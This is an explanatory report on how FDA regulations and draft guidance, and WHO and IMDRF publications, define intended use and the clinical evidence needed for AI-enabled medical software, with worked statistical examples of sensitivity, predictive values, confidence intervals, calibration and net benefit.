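# FDA and WHO guidance on intended use and clinical evidence for AI medical software

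## What intended use means and how medical software is tested

Medical software helps people find, predict or treat disease. Some of it runs inside a machine such as a scanner, and some runs on an ordinary computer, where it takes in an image, a heart trace or a patient's record and returns a finding. Much of the newer software relies on artificial intelligence (AI), which here means a model trained on past cases to make a prediction from an input. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether such products may go on sale. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, advises governments on them.

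Evaluation begins with a statement of what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, who will use it, where, and at what point in care. Without these details, a figure such as "95% accurate" has no clear meaning. The rest of this section covers the US law that gives the statement legal force and the statistics that developers and regulators use to test it.

### When software is a medical device

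The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reprints the definition of a device from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. An article intended to affect the structure or function of the body also counts, provided it does not work mainly by chemical action or by being metabolized, which excludes most drugs. Whether a product is a device therefore depends mostly on its intended purpose. For example, code that measures the outline of a dark patch is not a device in a photo editor, but it probably becomes one when a company sells it for spotting melanoma.

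The FDA applies this test to each function of a product separately. In Step 1 of its online questionnaire, developers list every software function and state whether the purpose of each is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. One application can therefore contain both a device function and functions that the FDA does not regulate.

Congress has also excluded some functions from the definition, through section 520(o) of the same Act. Hospital administration software may fall outside it, as may software that only stores, transfers or displays results. However, the FDA's *Step 2* still counts functions that raise an alarm when a measurement goes out of range as device functions. Some decision-support software for clinicians is also excluded, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Low-risk general wellness products may meet the definition of a device,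 but the agency may choose not to regulate them actively.

The legal definition of a device does not depend on AI. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) uses the term "AI-enabled device" for a device with at least one function that relies on an AI model. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026 and is not binding.

### Intended use and indications for use

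The intended use of a device is its general purpose or function. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), that purpose is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling. The FDA can infer this intent from what the company says (on the label, in advertisements, or in a salesperson's remarks), how it designed the product, and the circumstances in which it distributes it, without having to discover what its managers privately had in mind. The FDA added design to that list in August 2021, as the law firm King & Spalding shows in a marked-up copy of the parallel regulation for drugs. A company would therefore struggle to deny a diagnostic purpose if its label reads "for research only" but its sales staff tell hospitals that the software detects pneumonia.

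A product's intended use can also change after it goes on sale. A distributor who sells it for a use the manufacturer did not intend must supply labeling for the new use.

Indications for use are narrower than the intended use and fall within it. They describe the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is meant for. Some devices have indications so general that they are the same as the intended use. In *The 510(k) Program* (2014), its guidance on the most common route to market, the FDA calls these "tool type" indications and gives the example of a scalpel for cutting tissue. An indication for removing one type of cancerous cell is too specific to qualify.

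For diagnostic devices, the FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) ranks claims from general to specific, and each level adds something that a study has to show. At the lowest level, the maker claims only that the device measures something or takes a picture. At the next, the maker names a group of patients or a part of the body, and above that a clinical use for the measurement, such as diagnosis or screening. At the highest level, the maker claims an effect on patient outcomes, for instance that screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

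An invented statement makes the parts easier to see: *The software analyzes a 30-second heart trace to help nurses in general practices decide which adults aged 65 or over, with no known rhythm disorder, to refer for a full electrocardiogram for suspected atrial fibrillation.* (Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.)

| Part | In the statement | What it settles in a study |
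|---|---|---|
| Condition | Atrial fibrillation | How to establish who really has it |
| Patients | Adults of 65 or over with no known rhythm disorder | Whom to enroll |
| User | Practice nurses | Who records the traces and receives the results |
| Setting | General practices | The equipment, the working conditions and how common the disease is |
| Role in the decision | Choosing whom to refer | What a missed case or a false alarm leads to |

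Only the condition and the patients belong to the formal definition of indications for use. The FDA learns the other parts from the device's general purpose and labeling, and they matter just as much to the design of a study. If the nurse refers everyone the software flags, the relevant measure is standalone performance, meaning how well the software does with no human interpreting its output. If a cardiologist reads the trace with the software's help, the natural choice is a reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases with and without the software.

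The statute also links evidence to purpose. Section 513(a)(2) of the Act, which the FDA quotes in its 510(k) guidance, requires the agency to judge a device's safety and effectiveness for the people it is intended for and under the conditions of use in its labeling, rather than in general. In making that judgment, the agency must weigh probable benefit against probable risk.

### Three routes to the US market

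The FDA sorts devices into three classes by how much control they need. For Class I, general controls such as registration and good manufacturing practice are enough. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for a whole device type and often include particular tests. For Class III, neither kind of control gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, so the maker usually has to prove that the individual product is safe and effective. Most Class I devices and some in Class II can go on sale without any review.

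The rest take one of three main routes, and this report calls a device "authorized" if it has passed any of them.

- **510(k)**, after the section of the Act. The maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Most Class II devices take this route, and the FDA "clears" them.
- **De Novo**, for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate. The FDA "grants" the request, and the device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.
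- **Premarket approval (PMA)**, for the highest-risk devices. The FDA "approves" the application.

To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and leave the device as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA rejects a "split predicate," in which a maker takes the intended use from one product and the technology from another.

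A PMA applicant demonstrates safety and effectiveness independently, while a 510(k) applicant relies in part on the FDA's earlier finding about the predicate. The FDA calls the predicate a "proxy" for an independent judgment. The 510(k) applicant has to account for differences between the two products, with more evidence as those differences grow. The first requirement exists because the earlier finding doesn't cover a product with a different intended use, however similar the two products are.

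The FDA's 1998 guidance describes two decisions about adding a specific claim to an ultrasound device whose general indication was evaluating soft tissue. When a maker wanted to add the discrimination of small parts such as tendons and nerves, the agency found the device equivalent, because the new claim only named anatomical detail that a better scanner could show. When the added claim was to help tell benign from malignant breast lesions, the agency found the device not equivalent, because a false negative could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy, a far greater risk than a false negative in general ultrasound. The agency also found a blood test for clotting factor VII not equivalent when its purpose changed from testing patients with a suspected deficiency to predicting stroke in adults without symptoms, even though the laboratory measurement was the same.

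A new use can also change what a study has to measure. In an FDA example, the maker of a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue wanted to market it for treating atrial fibrillation. Showing that the device destroys tissue was no longer enough. The maker now needed a clinical study of outcomes and a PMA.

Not every change in indications has this effect. The FDA accepted a test for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in children based on one for ulcer patients generally, because much was already known about how such tests perform at different ages. But it pays particular attention to changes from diagnosis to screening or the reverse, changes from performing a function to treating a disease, and changes in the patient population, part of the body or clinical setting, such as from hospital to home. According to an audit the FDA cites, a new intended use accounted for only about 10%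 of its decisions that a device was not equivalent.

An AI-enabled device can still use the 510(k) route. The FDA notes in its draft that such a device can be equivalent to one without AI if the two share an intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because clearance depends on a comparison, how much it shows about a product depends partly on how well the predicate was tested. Congress has told the agency to request only the minimum information necessary to decide on equivalence.

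### Why a doctor may use a device outside its label

The FDA regulates a maker's claims about a device, but not a doctor's choice of treatment. Under the United States Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the device law limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device "for any condition or disease" within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A cardiologist could therefore use the hypothetical heart-trace software off-label on a 40-year-old, even though its label covers only patients 65 and older.

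The maker has no such freedom. The same section leaves in place the ban on promoting unapproved uses and the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labeling. A company may learn from its support desk that customers use its product off-label. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, such knowledge can be evidence of intent, but the FDA will not treat a company as intending a new use of an authorized device solely because the company knows that health care providers use the device that way.

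In a 510(k) review, the statute requires reviewers to determine intended use from the proposed labeling. If they see a reasonable likelihood of another use that could cause harm, they can clear the device with limitations. Off-label use is otherwise legal and may be good medicine, but the maker's studies may not cover it. Those studies measured performance only for certain patients and conditions, so a clinician who uses the device outside them has to judge whether that performance still holds.

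### What the WHO can and cannot do

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) gives the WHO powers that apply to its member states. The WHO does not authorize devices for sale or regulate companies. Its governing assembly can adopt a convention by a two-thirds vote, but the convention binds a country only once that country accepts it. The assembly can also adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including standards for diagnostic procedures in international use, and these take effect for every member that does not opt out in time. It can make recommendations on any health matter.

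WHO's main publication on regulating medical AI, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023), came out of a working group of regulators, policy-makers, academics and companies. WHO presents it as a resource, "not intended as guidance, as a regulatory framework or policy", so governments can copy from it or ignore it.

The WHO still influences how countries regulate and buy medical products. It publishes a model framework, described in its overview *Medical devices*, that countries can use to build their own device regulation. It also runs a prequalification program, which assesses health products, including diagnostic tests, to guide purchases by UN agencies and member states. The WHO warns manufacturers that prequalification "does not imply any approval", but companies that hope to sell to those buyers have good reason to seek it. WHO's *Prequalification of health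 products* (2026) reports that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines, and that oversight of medical devices is worse. Health ministries in such countries may have to rely mostly on outside advice.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Investigators score a test against a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. This may be a biopsy, a panel of experts or months of follow-up. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends comparing the test with the reference standard in people from the intended use population. Each patient is a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN).

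The FDA gives an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the condition. The test is positive for 44 of them and misses the other 7. Of the 169 patients without the condition, 168 test negative and 1 tests positive. The sensitivity and specificity below are the FDA's own calculations, and the other values are derived from the same counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
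| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition who test positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 86.3% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without it who test negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.4% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of positive results that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 97.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are right | TN / (TN + FN) | 96.0% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | How much a positive result multiplies the odds of disease | sensitivity / (1 − specificity) | 146 |
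| Negative likelihood ratio | How much a negative result multiplies those odds | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.14 |

Sensitivity and specificity are only meaningful together, because a program that labels everyone as sick has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

These figures are estimates from one sample of patients. A study never determines a test's true sensitivity, as the EQUATOR Network's *Estimates of accuracy* puts it in advice to researchers on reporting their results. Investigators therefore add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For a proportion *p* measured in *n* patients, one common version, the score interval, runs between

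(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

In the FDA's example this gives 74.3% to 93.2% for sensitivity and 96.7% to 99.9% for specificity. The sensitivity range is much wider, partly because it is based on only 51 people, but more because a proportion near 100% varies less from sample to sample than one of 86%. A test with a measured sensitivity of 86% could therefore miss one case in four.

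Enrolling more patients narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce bias. The FDA warns in particular of spectrum bias, which arises when important kinds of patient are missing from the study. If investigators compare very healthy people with severely ill ones and leave out the difficult cases in between, the test will look better than it is in practice.

When no reference standard exists and nobody can construct one, investigators can compare the new test with an older test. The FDA wants them to report the results as positive and negative percent agreement, because two tests can agree and both be wrong.

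### Why the setting changes what a result means

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test behaves once the patient's condition is known. A doctor with a positive result in hand has the opposite problem, and the answer depends heavily on prevalence, the share of the tested patients who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

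For example, a specialist clinic and a screening program might each use a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 people. The disease is present in 20% of the clinic's patients and 1% of the people screened.

| | Specialist clinic (20%) | Screening program (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True positives | 180 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 1 |
| Do not have the disease | 800 | 990 |
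| False positives | 80 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 9/108 = 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 720/740 = 97% | 891/892 = 99.9% |

With the same software, about seven in ten positive results are right in the clinic, but only one in twelve is right in the screening program. That many false positives may be tolerable if a positive result leads to a cheap and harmless second test, but it is a serious problem if it leads to surgery.

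Likelihood ratios give the same answer with less arithmetic. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the test's positive likelihood ratio, which is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. In the screening program, they rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 8%.

The example makes the test look better than it may be in screening, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, when both can change. People in a screening program tend to have earlier and milder disease than patients a doctor has already referred, and mild disease is often harder to detect. A developer who wants to move software from the clinic into screening can repeat the arithmetic above, but needs new data to know whether the 90% figures still hold.

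### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

Most AI models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as a positive result, called the operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold.

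The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes this as a single number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. Developers like to quote the AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. In clinical use, though, the software runs at one threshold, and a model with an excellent AUC can still miss too many patients with the condition at that threshold.

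The area measures only ranking. If the software reports a probability, users also need to know about its calibration, which is whether the probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the condition. More generally, P(condition | predicted risk = p) = p for every value of p. Halving all of such a model's predictions would make every stated risk too low, but it would not change the order of the patients, and so would not change the area. Moving software to a new setting can also make its probabilities wrong. Software trained in the specialist clinic to print "69%" beside each positive result would be well calibrated there, but in the screening program it would print the same number beside people whose real risk was 8%.

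## The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what the maker of an AI-enabled device should include in an application to sell it, whether 510(k), De Novo or PMA. Much of the advice applies mainly to machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The draft is the agency's main explanation of how a maker should design a study to test a device's intended use.

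The draft guidance is nonbinding, and a final version would be too. The FDA uses "should" for what it recommends but does not require, and a maker may choose another approach that satisfies the law. According to *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, the agency had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only the more advanced kinds.

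The FDA at first made finalizing its 2025 draft guidance a second-tier priority, placing it on the "B-list" in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, along with draft guidance on generative AI. The FDA had not issued a final version of the 2025 draft by early December 2026.

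### How the device description shapes the tests

The FDA asks makers to describe much more about the device than its formal indications for use. The table pairs the main items with the testing recommendations they lead to elsewhere in the draft.

| What the maker describes | What follows for testing |
|---|---|
| Users, their qualifications and their training | Who takes part in reader and usability studies, and whether to report results by skill level |
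| Setting, such as a clinic or the patient's home | Where to collect the test data |
| Clinical circumstances that lead to use | Which patients to enroll, and how severe their disease should be |
| How users act on the output | Which errors matter most, and so what the study should measure |
| Degree of automation compared with current care | Standalone tests, reader studies or both |
| Inputs and compatible equipment | Separate results for each type of scanner, camera or recorder |
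| Thresholds and other settings that users can change | Results at each operating point, including for subgroups |

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical heart-trace software writes that practice nurses will record the traces on any of three models of recorder. If cardiac technicians made every recording in the study on a single model, the results would provide little evidence about that use. The maker would need recordings made by nurses and results for each model. If each practice can choose between a sensitive setting and a stricter one, the maker also has to report performance at both and explain how it chose them to suit the indications for use. Nurses must be able to tell which setting is on.

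Details about inputs that seem trivial can matter too. The FDA points out that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field labeled "sex," but one may record sex at birth while the other records the sex patients report.

### Two meanings of "validation"

AI developers often use "validation" to mean trying different settings for a model on data they have set aside and keeping the version that scores best. The FDA asks them to avoid this usage in applications. In its quality regulations, validation means objective evidence that a product can consistently meet "the particular requirements for a specific intended use." The agency planned to replace most of those regulations with an international standard in February 2026, but it considers the two substantially similar.

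The FDA uses "development" to mean everything developers do to train, adjust and compare versions of a model, including what they call internal testing. Validation comes afterwards, on data that was not used in development. This matters because a model chosen for its score on one set of patients will often do worse on the next.

The draft illustrates this with an invented device that reads a 10-second electrocardiogram to help screen adults for "Disease X," which the FDA defines by the thickness of the heart wall on an ultrasound scan. The model had a sensitivity of 87% during development, with patients from two hospital networks, and 84% in the validation study, with 25,000 patients from five wholly or partly different US health systems. However, the FDA's sample summary uses the 87% figure in the table that compares the device with its predicate, which had a sensitivity of 82%. The table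 therefore shows an advantage of five percentage points, while the validation study supports an advantage of two.

The FDA also wants a record of which version of the model the manufacturer tested and how it differs from the version on sale. A manufacturer that adjusts the model after seeing the test results has used the test data for development.

### Which study suits which use

The FDA places AI-enabled devices on a spectrum from software that acts largely by itself to software that helps a person decide. For more autonomous products, it emphasizes standalone performance. For software that helps a person decide, investigators also need to know whether users do at least as well with it as they do without it or with another device. Reader studies are therefore usually the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret medical images. Some products need both standalone and reader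 studies, and a good standalone score can't replace a reader study because clinicians may ignore correct prompts or follow wrong ones.

The draft has separate suggestions for software with other purposes. If the software estimates something that doctors can already measure by an accepted method, the maker may need a precision study, which tests how much the answer varies when nothing about the patient has changed. *Repeatability* is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, for instance with the same operator and machine. *Reproducibility* is the agreement when those conditions differ. Investigators summarize the variation as a standard deviation, or as a percentage of the average result:

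coefficient of variation = 100 × standard deviation / mean.

If repeated measurements average 50 units with a standard deviation of 2, the coefficient of variation is 4%. Precision studies are fairly cheap because they need no reference standard, and the FDA suggests that makers use them to improve a product before its main clinical study. But without a reference standard, they can't show that the measurements are right, because a device can make the same error every time.

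Not every product can be studied through repeated measurements. Repeating a test may expose patients to more radiation, and a blood-pressure monitor may never measure the same true value twice. For software that follows a patient over time and needs periodic recalibration, the FDA suggests testing whether its readings stay stable and track real changes. Software that resembles a questionnaire and measures something less well defined may need evidence of construct validity, meaning that it measures what its maker claims.

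Prognostic predictions take the longest to test because the outcomes happen later. If a device predicts that a patient has a 20% risk of heart failure within five years, investigators need data that follow patients for five years, and survival analysis to account for those who die or leave the study early. They can then compare the predicted risks with what happened, and check whether patients with higher scores developed heart failure more often.

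### Choosing the test data

Models can learn to rely on irrelevant features of their training data. If doctors tend to photograph suspected melanomas beside a ruler, a model may learn to recognize the ruler. The FDA warns that such a shortcut is especially hard to detect when the test data contain the same pattern, because the model will appear accurate. Test data should therefore generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and the maker should keep them away from the people who develop the model.

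The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. It also favors a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital. A single site may be enough for early work, but it usually can't represent the intended patients.

Makers can use data from other countries but have to explain how the patients, the disease and medical practice there compare with those in the United States. The FDA says AI-enabled devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can be more sensitive to quirks of the data and users are unlikely to notice. It doesn't give a percentage, but it encourages makers to discuss foreign data with the agency early.

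Developers may remove incomplete or duplicate records from training data. They should process test data only in the ways the finished product will process its inputs, since clinics won't clean each record by hand. The people who decide whether a patient has the disease should not see the software's output, and the people who use that output should not see those decisions. If the reference standard is clinicians' judgment, the FDA wants to know how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what they saw, and how often they disagreed.

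### Metrics for each kind of output

The draft's advice on metrics depends on the form of the output.

| Output | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios |
| One of several risk groups | Risk before and after the test, and likelihood ratios |
| A score for the risk of disease | Calibration plot, ROC curve and decision curve analysis; for biomarkers, also a predictiveness curve |
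| A measurement on a continuous scale | Mean absolute error, root mean squared error, scatter plot, Deming regression and Bland–Altman analysis |

The aim is for a device's measurements to agree with those of an accepted method. If *d* is the device's reading and *r* the reference value, the mean absolute error is the average of |d − r|. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average of (d − r)², which gives large errors more weight. Deming regression fits a line while allowing for error in both methods. A Bland–Altman plot shows how the difference between the two methods changes with the size of the measurement. These analyses detect faults that correlation would miss, such as a device that always reads 10 units too high, since its readings still correlate perfectly with the true values.

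Decision curve analysis depends most directly on the intended use, because it takes account of what a false alarm costs. It starts from the lowest risk, *t*, at which a clinician would act. A doctor who would refer patients at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary referrals for each case found, so a false positive counts for one ninth as much as a true positive. Among *n* patients,

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

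In the Disease X example, 20% of patients have the disease. Of every 1,000 patients, the software correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136. If doctors would order the follow-up test at any risk above a 10% threshold, the software's net benefit is 0.168 − 0.136/9, or 0.153. Referring all 1,000 would give 0.2 − 0.8/9, or 0.111, so the software is worth using. But if the test is so cheap and safe that the threshold is about 4.6% or lower, referring everyone does at least as well.

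### Setting a goal before the study

The FDA wants makers to set the study protocol, the statistical plan and the criteria for success in advance, and to justify each goal clinically, for instance with published research. The agency does not name a minimum sensitivity or specificity for AI-enabled devices in general. A single minimum would make little sense because the consequences of an error vary so much.

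The main analysis should account for chance, typically by comparing the goal with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval rather than with the measured figure alone. Suppose the maker of the heart-trace software requires this lower limit to be at least 85% for sensitivity. The software flags 162 of the study's 180 patients with atrial fibrillation, or 90%. The Wilson score interval runs from 84.7% to 93.6%, so the study narrowly fails. If the software had found one more patient, the lower limit would have been 85.4%.

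This result reflects the size of the study more than the quality of the software. Even if the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 180 such patients has slightly less than an even chance of meeting the goal. For an 80% chance, the maker needs about 360. The FDA therefore asks makers to justify their sample size. A maker can't simply add patients after narrowly missing the goal, because testing again until the result is good enough makes a poor device more likely to pass.

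Finding those patients may be hard. If 2% of the people eligible for the software have atrial fibrillation, the maker has to enroll 18,000 people to find 360 with the condition. Archived records make this easier, and the FDA accepts retrospective studies, but it wants the rules for selecting records set before the study starts. Using several recordings from one patient does not replace enrolling more patients. Treating those recordings as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow, so the FDA suggests methods that keep each patient's results together.

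The choice of measure can also hide an assumption about how common the disease is. In the Disease X example, the lower limits had to reach 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. The software met both goals, but it met the second partly because a fifth of the patients had the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where 2% have the disease, the positive predictive value would be about 9%.

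The FDA also calls for a comparator, which can be a clinician, another device validated for the same intended use, or standard care. The comparator has to assess the same patients as the device, because otherwise one of them may get easier cases. The draft says diagnostic accuracy is "always" compared in this way, but its Disease X example uses fixed numbers as goals and gives only placeholder figures for standard care.

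### When software rejects difficult cases

Many products first check the quality of an image or recording and return an error message if it is too poor. The FDA warns that some rejected cases may be difficult cases rather than poor-quality ones. It describes two hypothetical phone apps that detect skin disease with the same model. The app that rejects more photographs appears more accurate because the hard cases it rejects are excluded from the accuracy calculation.

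The FDA advises makers to report how many cases the quality filter rejects and to repeat the analysis as if the model had got all of them wrong. Suppose the study of the heart-trace software included 180 patients with atrial fibrillation and the filter had discarded another 20. If the software would have missed all 20, it finds 162 of 200, a sensitivity of 81%, with an interval from 75.0% to 85.8%. If it would have found all 20, its sensitivity is 91%, and the original result can't be used to tell where the true figure lies between 81% and 91%.

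How much this matters depends on what users do next. If nurses send everyone with an unreadable trace for a full electrocardiogram, those 20 patients still get a diagnosis, but there are more referrals. If nurses do nothing after an error message, the software has in practice missed all 20.

### Subgroups

A good average can hide poor performance in one group of patients. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease features, clinical site and equipment, and, where relevant, by the user's skill and the device's settings. If the software performs poorly in one group, the manufacturer may have to narrow the intended population.

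The FDA does not expect every subgroup to be large enough for a firm conclusion. If the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a group, such as that the software works well in people over 80, the study needs enough people in that group to test the claim statistically. For other subgroups, it needs only a reasonable number, enough for the results to have some meaning.

Some figures in the Disease X example are based on too few patients to be precise. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the study, or about 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% comes from about 15 patients, and its confidence interval would run from roughly 59% to 95%. The FDA left the intervals blank because the example is fictional, but it tells makers to include them for all results.

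### Usability and the model card

Accurate software can still cause harm if people misunderstand its output. Every maker who applies to the FDA should analyze the tasks users perform. If a device has a "critical task," one that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all, the maker should also conduct human factors validation, a formal test with intended users. For other devices, the FDA suggests that makers may use a less formal usability evaluation to show that their safeguards work.

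A usability test should establish whether users can find the information they need and use it to make a decision. Errors are more likely when users have little training, have to act urgently or can't see a biological reason for the result. Explanations don't always help. For example, a heat map that marks the parts of an image behind a finding may increase confidence in a wrong answer, so the FDA wants makers to test such features with the people who will use them. It also warns that telling users about a serious weakness, such as poor performance in some patients, may not be enough to control the risk.

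A model card is a short, structured summary of a device for its users and the public. It covers intended use, users, inputs, accuracy, test data, known gaps and plans for updates. According to the card for Disease X, the model's performance in patients under 40 is uncertain because they made up only 10% of the patients in development and validation. The FDA doesn't require a card but encourages makers to include the same information in their public summaries, even in another format.

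### When the FDA expects monitoring

A model may gradually lose accuracy as patients, equipment and clinical habits change. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, has given this as one reason for monitoring, MedTech Dive reported. Users may not notice the loss, because few people look at individual results in a highly automated process, and the doctor who sees whether a prediction came true may not be the one who saw the score.

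The FDA says manufacturers should generally have a postmarket monitoring plan as part of their quality systems, but it doesn't always ask to see one before authorization. For a 510(k), it generally requires a plan only when the special controls for that type of device include one. In a De Novo decision, the FDA may make monitoring a special control, which then applies to later devices of the same type. For a PMA, it can require a plan as a condition of approval. Manufacturers that rely on monitoring to control a risk should describe the plan in their application, whichever route they use.

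A monitoring plan should cover changes in accuracy, patients, inputs and users' behavior, and describe how the manufacturer will respond. In the Disease X example, each new site can run the software for a month on some of its patients before wider use. The software then recalculates its performance every six months and emails the site and the manufacturer if the result is out of range. The example doesn't explain where the reference results would come from. Patients with a negative result from the software may never have an ultrasound scan, and without one nobody can tell whether the software missed the disease.

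### Changing the model after authorization

Retraining a model can alter its performance enough to require a new application. Makers can avoid repeated applications with an optional predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which they describe future changes and which the FDA authorizes together with the device. The guidance on these plans is final, unlike the January 2025 draft. The FDA issued one version on December 4, 2024, and the current one on August 18, 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025).

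The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lists three parts of a plan: a description of the changes; the methods for developing, validating and releasing them; and an assessment of their impact. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the December version, officials said the methods should cover the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of updates. Makers should assess the effects of each change and of all the changes together.

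Before releasing an update, the maker checks that the plan includes the change and that the work followed the authorized methods and met the performance criteria. If so, the maker documents the change and releases it without a new application. Otherwise the maker must reassess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new application. The August version also lets makers release each covered change without a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

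The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. An update that processes images 20% faster and meets this condition can go ahead. A version for a different dose of the drug can't, because the plan doesn't mention it and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

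Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. They should generally keep it within its indications for use as well, though officials in the FDA webinar said a plan may include certain changes to the indications, such as adding a compatible device. The agency also allows a plan to cover performance improvements, new sources of the same kind of input, and retraining for a particular group within the population for which the device is already indicated.

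For the heart-trace software, a plan could therefore include retraining on more patients over 80 or adding support for a fourth model of recorder. Extending the software to 40-year-olds would change the indicated population, so the maker should expect to file a new application. Letting the software diagnose atrial fibrillation without a full electrocardiogram would change its intended use, which no plan could cover, however accurate the new version was.

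A company that uses a device with a plan as its predicate has to compare its own product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes were made under the plan.

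## The WHO's guidance on evidence for AI in health

The FDA's guidance covers what companies should submit before they sell a device in the United States. The WHO also has to help governments that have few or no staff who can review medical software. Two of its publications deal with the evidence that these governments, and the developers who supply them, should look for.

The first, *Generating evidence for artificial intelligence-based medical devices*, came out in 2021. In Harvard Medical School's *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices*, one of the groups behind the document says its purpose is to explain to developers, researchers, policy-makers and implementers what evidence a device needs, from development to monitoring after it goes on sale. The second, *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, followed in October 2023. In its announcement, which the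 World Federation of Neurology (2023) reposted, the WHO called it "new guidance," although the people who wrote it had declined to call it that.

The WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for information and communications technology, jointly ran the group that produced the 2023 publication. An FDA official led the team that wrote its documentation chapter, so some overlap with the FDA's advice is unsurprising.

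### The IMDRF's model of evidence

Both publications draw on a 2017 model from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which the FDA and other national regulators develop common approaches. IMDRF's April 2026 draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, repeats some of the model's definitions.

The model starts with a *valid clinical association*, which means that accepted science or new research links the software's output to a real condition. For the hypothetical heart-trace software, this is the link between irregular heartbeat gaps and atrial fibrillation, which cardiologists established long ago. *Analytical validation* shows that the software turns its inputs into correct and repeatable outputs, in this case measurements of those gaps. *Clinical validation* shows that the outputs achieve the intended purpose in the intended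 patients and setting, in this case that nurses who use the software refer the right people.

A product can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, software that claims to detect depression from a person's voice might measure pitch perfectly, but the measurement would be useless if pitch had no reliable connection with depression.

The IMDRF also sorts software into four risk categories, from I (lowest) to IV (highest), which are separate from the FDA's three device classes. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how important the output is to the decision, as the WHO shows in this table.

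| Patient's condition | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

If a regulator regards atrial fibrillation as serious, the heart-trace software falls into category II, because its output drives the decision to refer a patient for a full electrocardiogram. If doctors prescribed blood thinners on the software's result alone, it would be in category III. A version that diagnosed a rhythm likely to kill within minutes would be in category IV, even if it used the same model.

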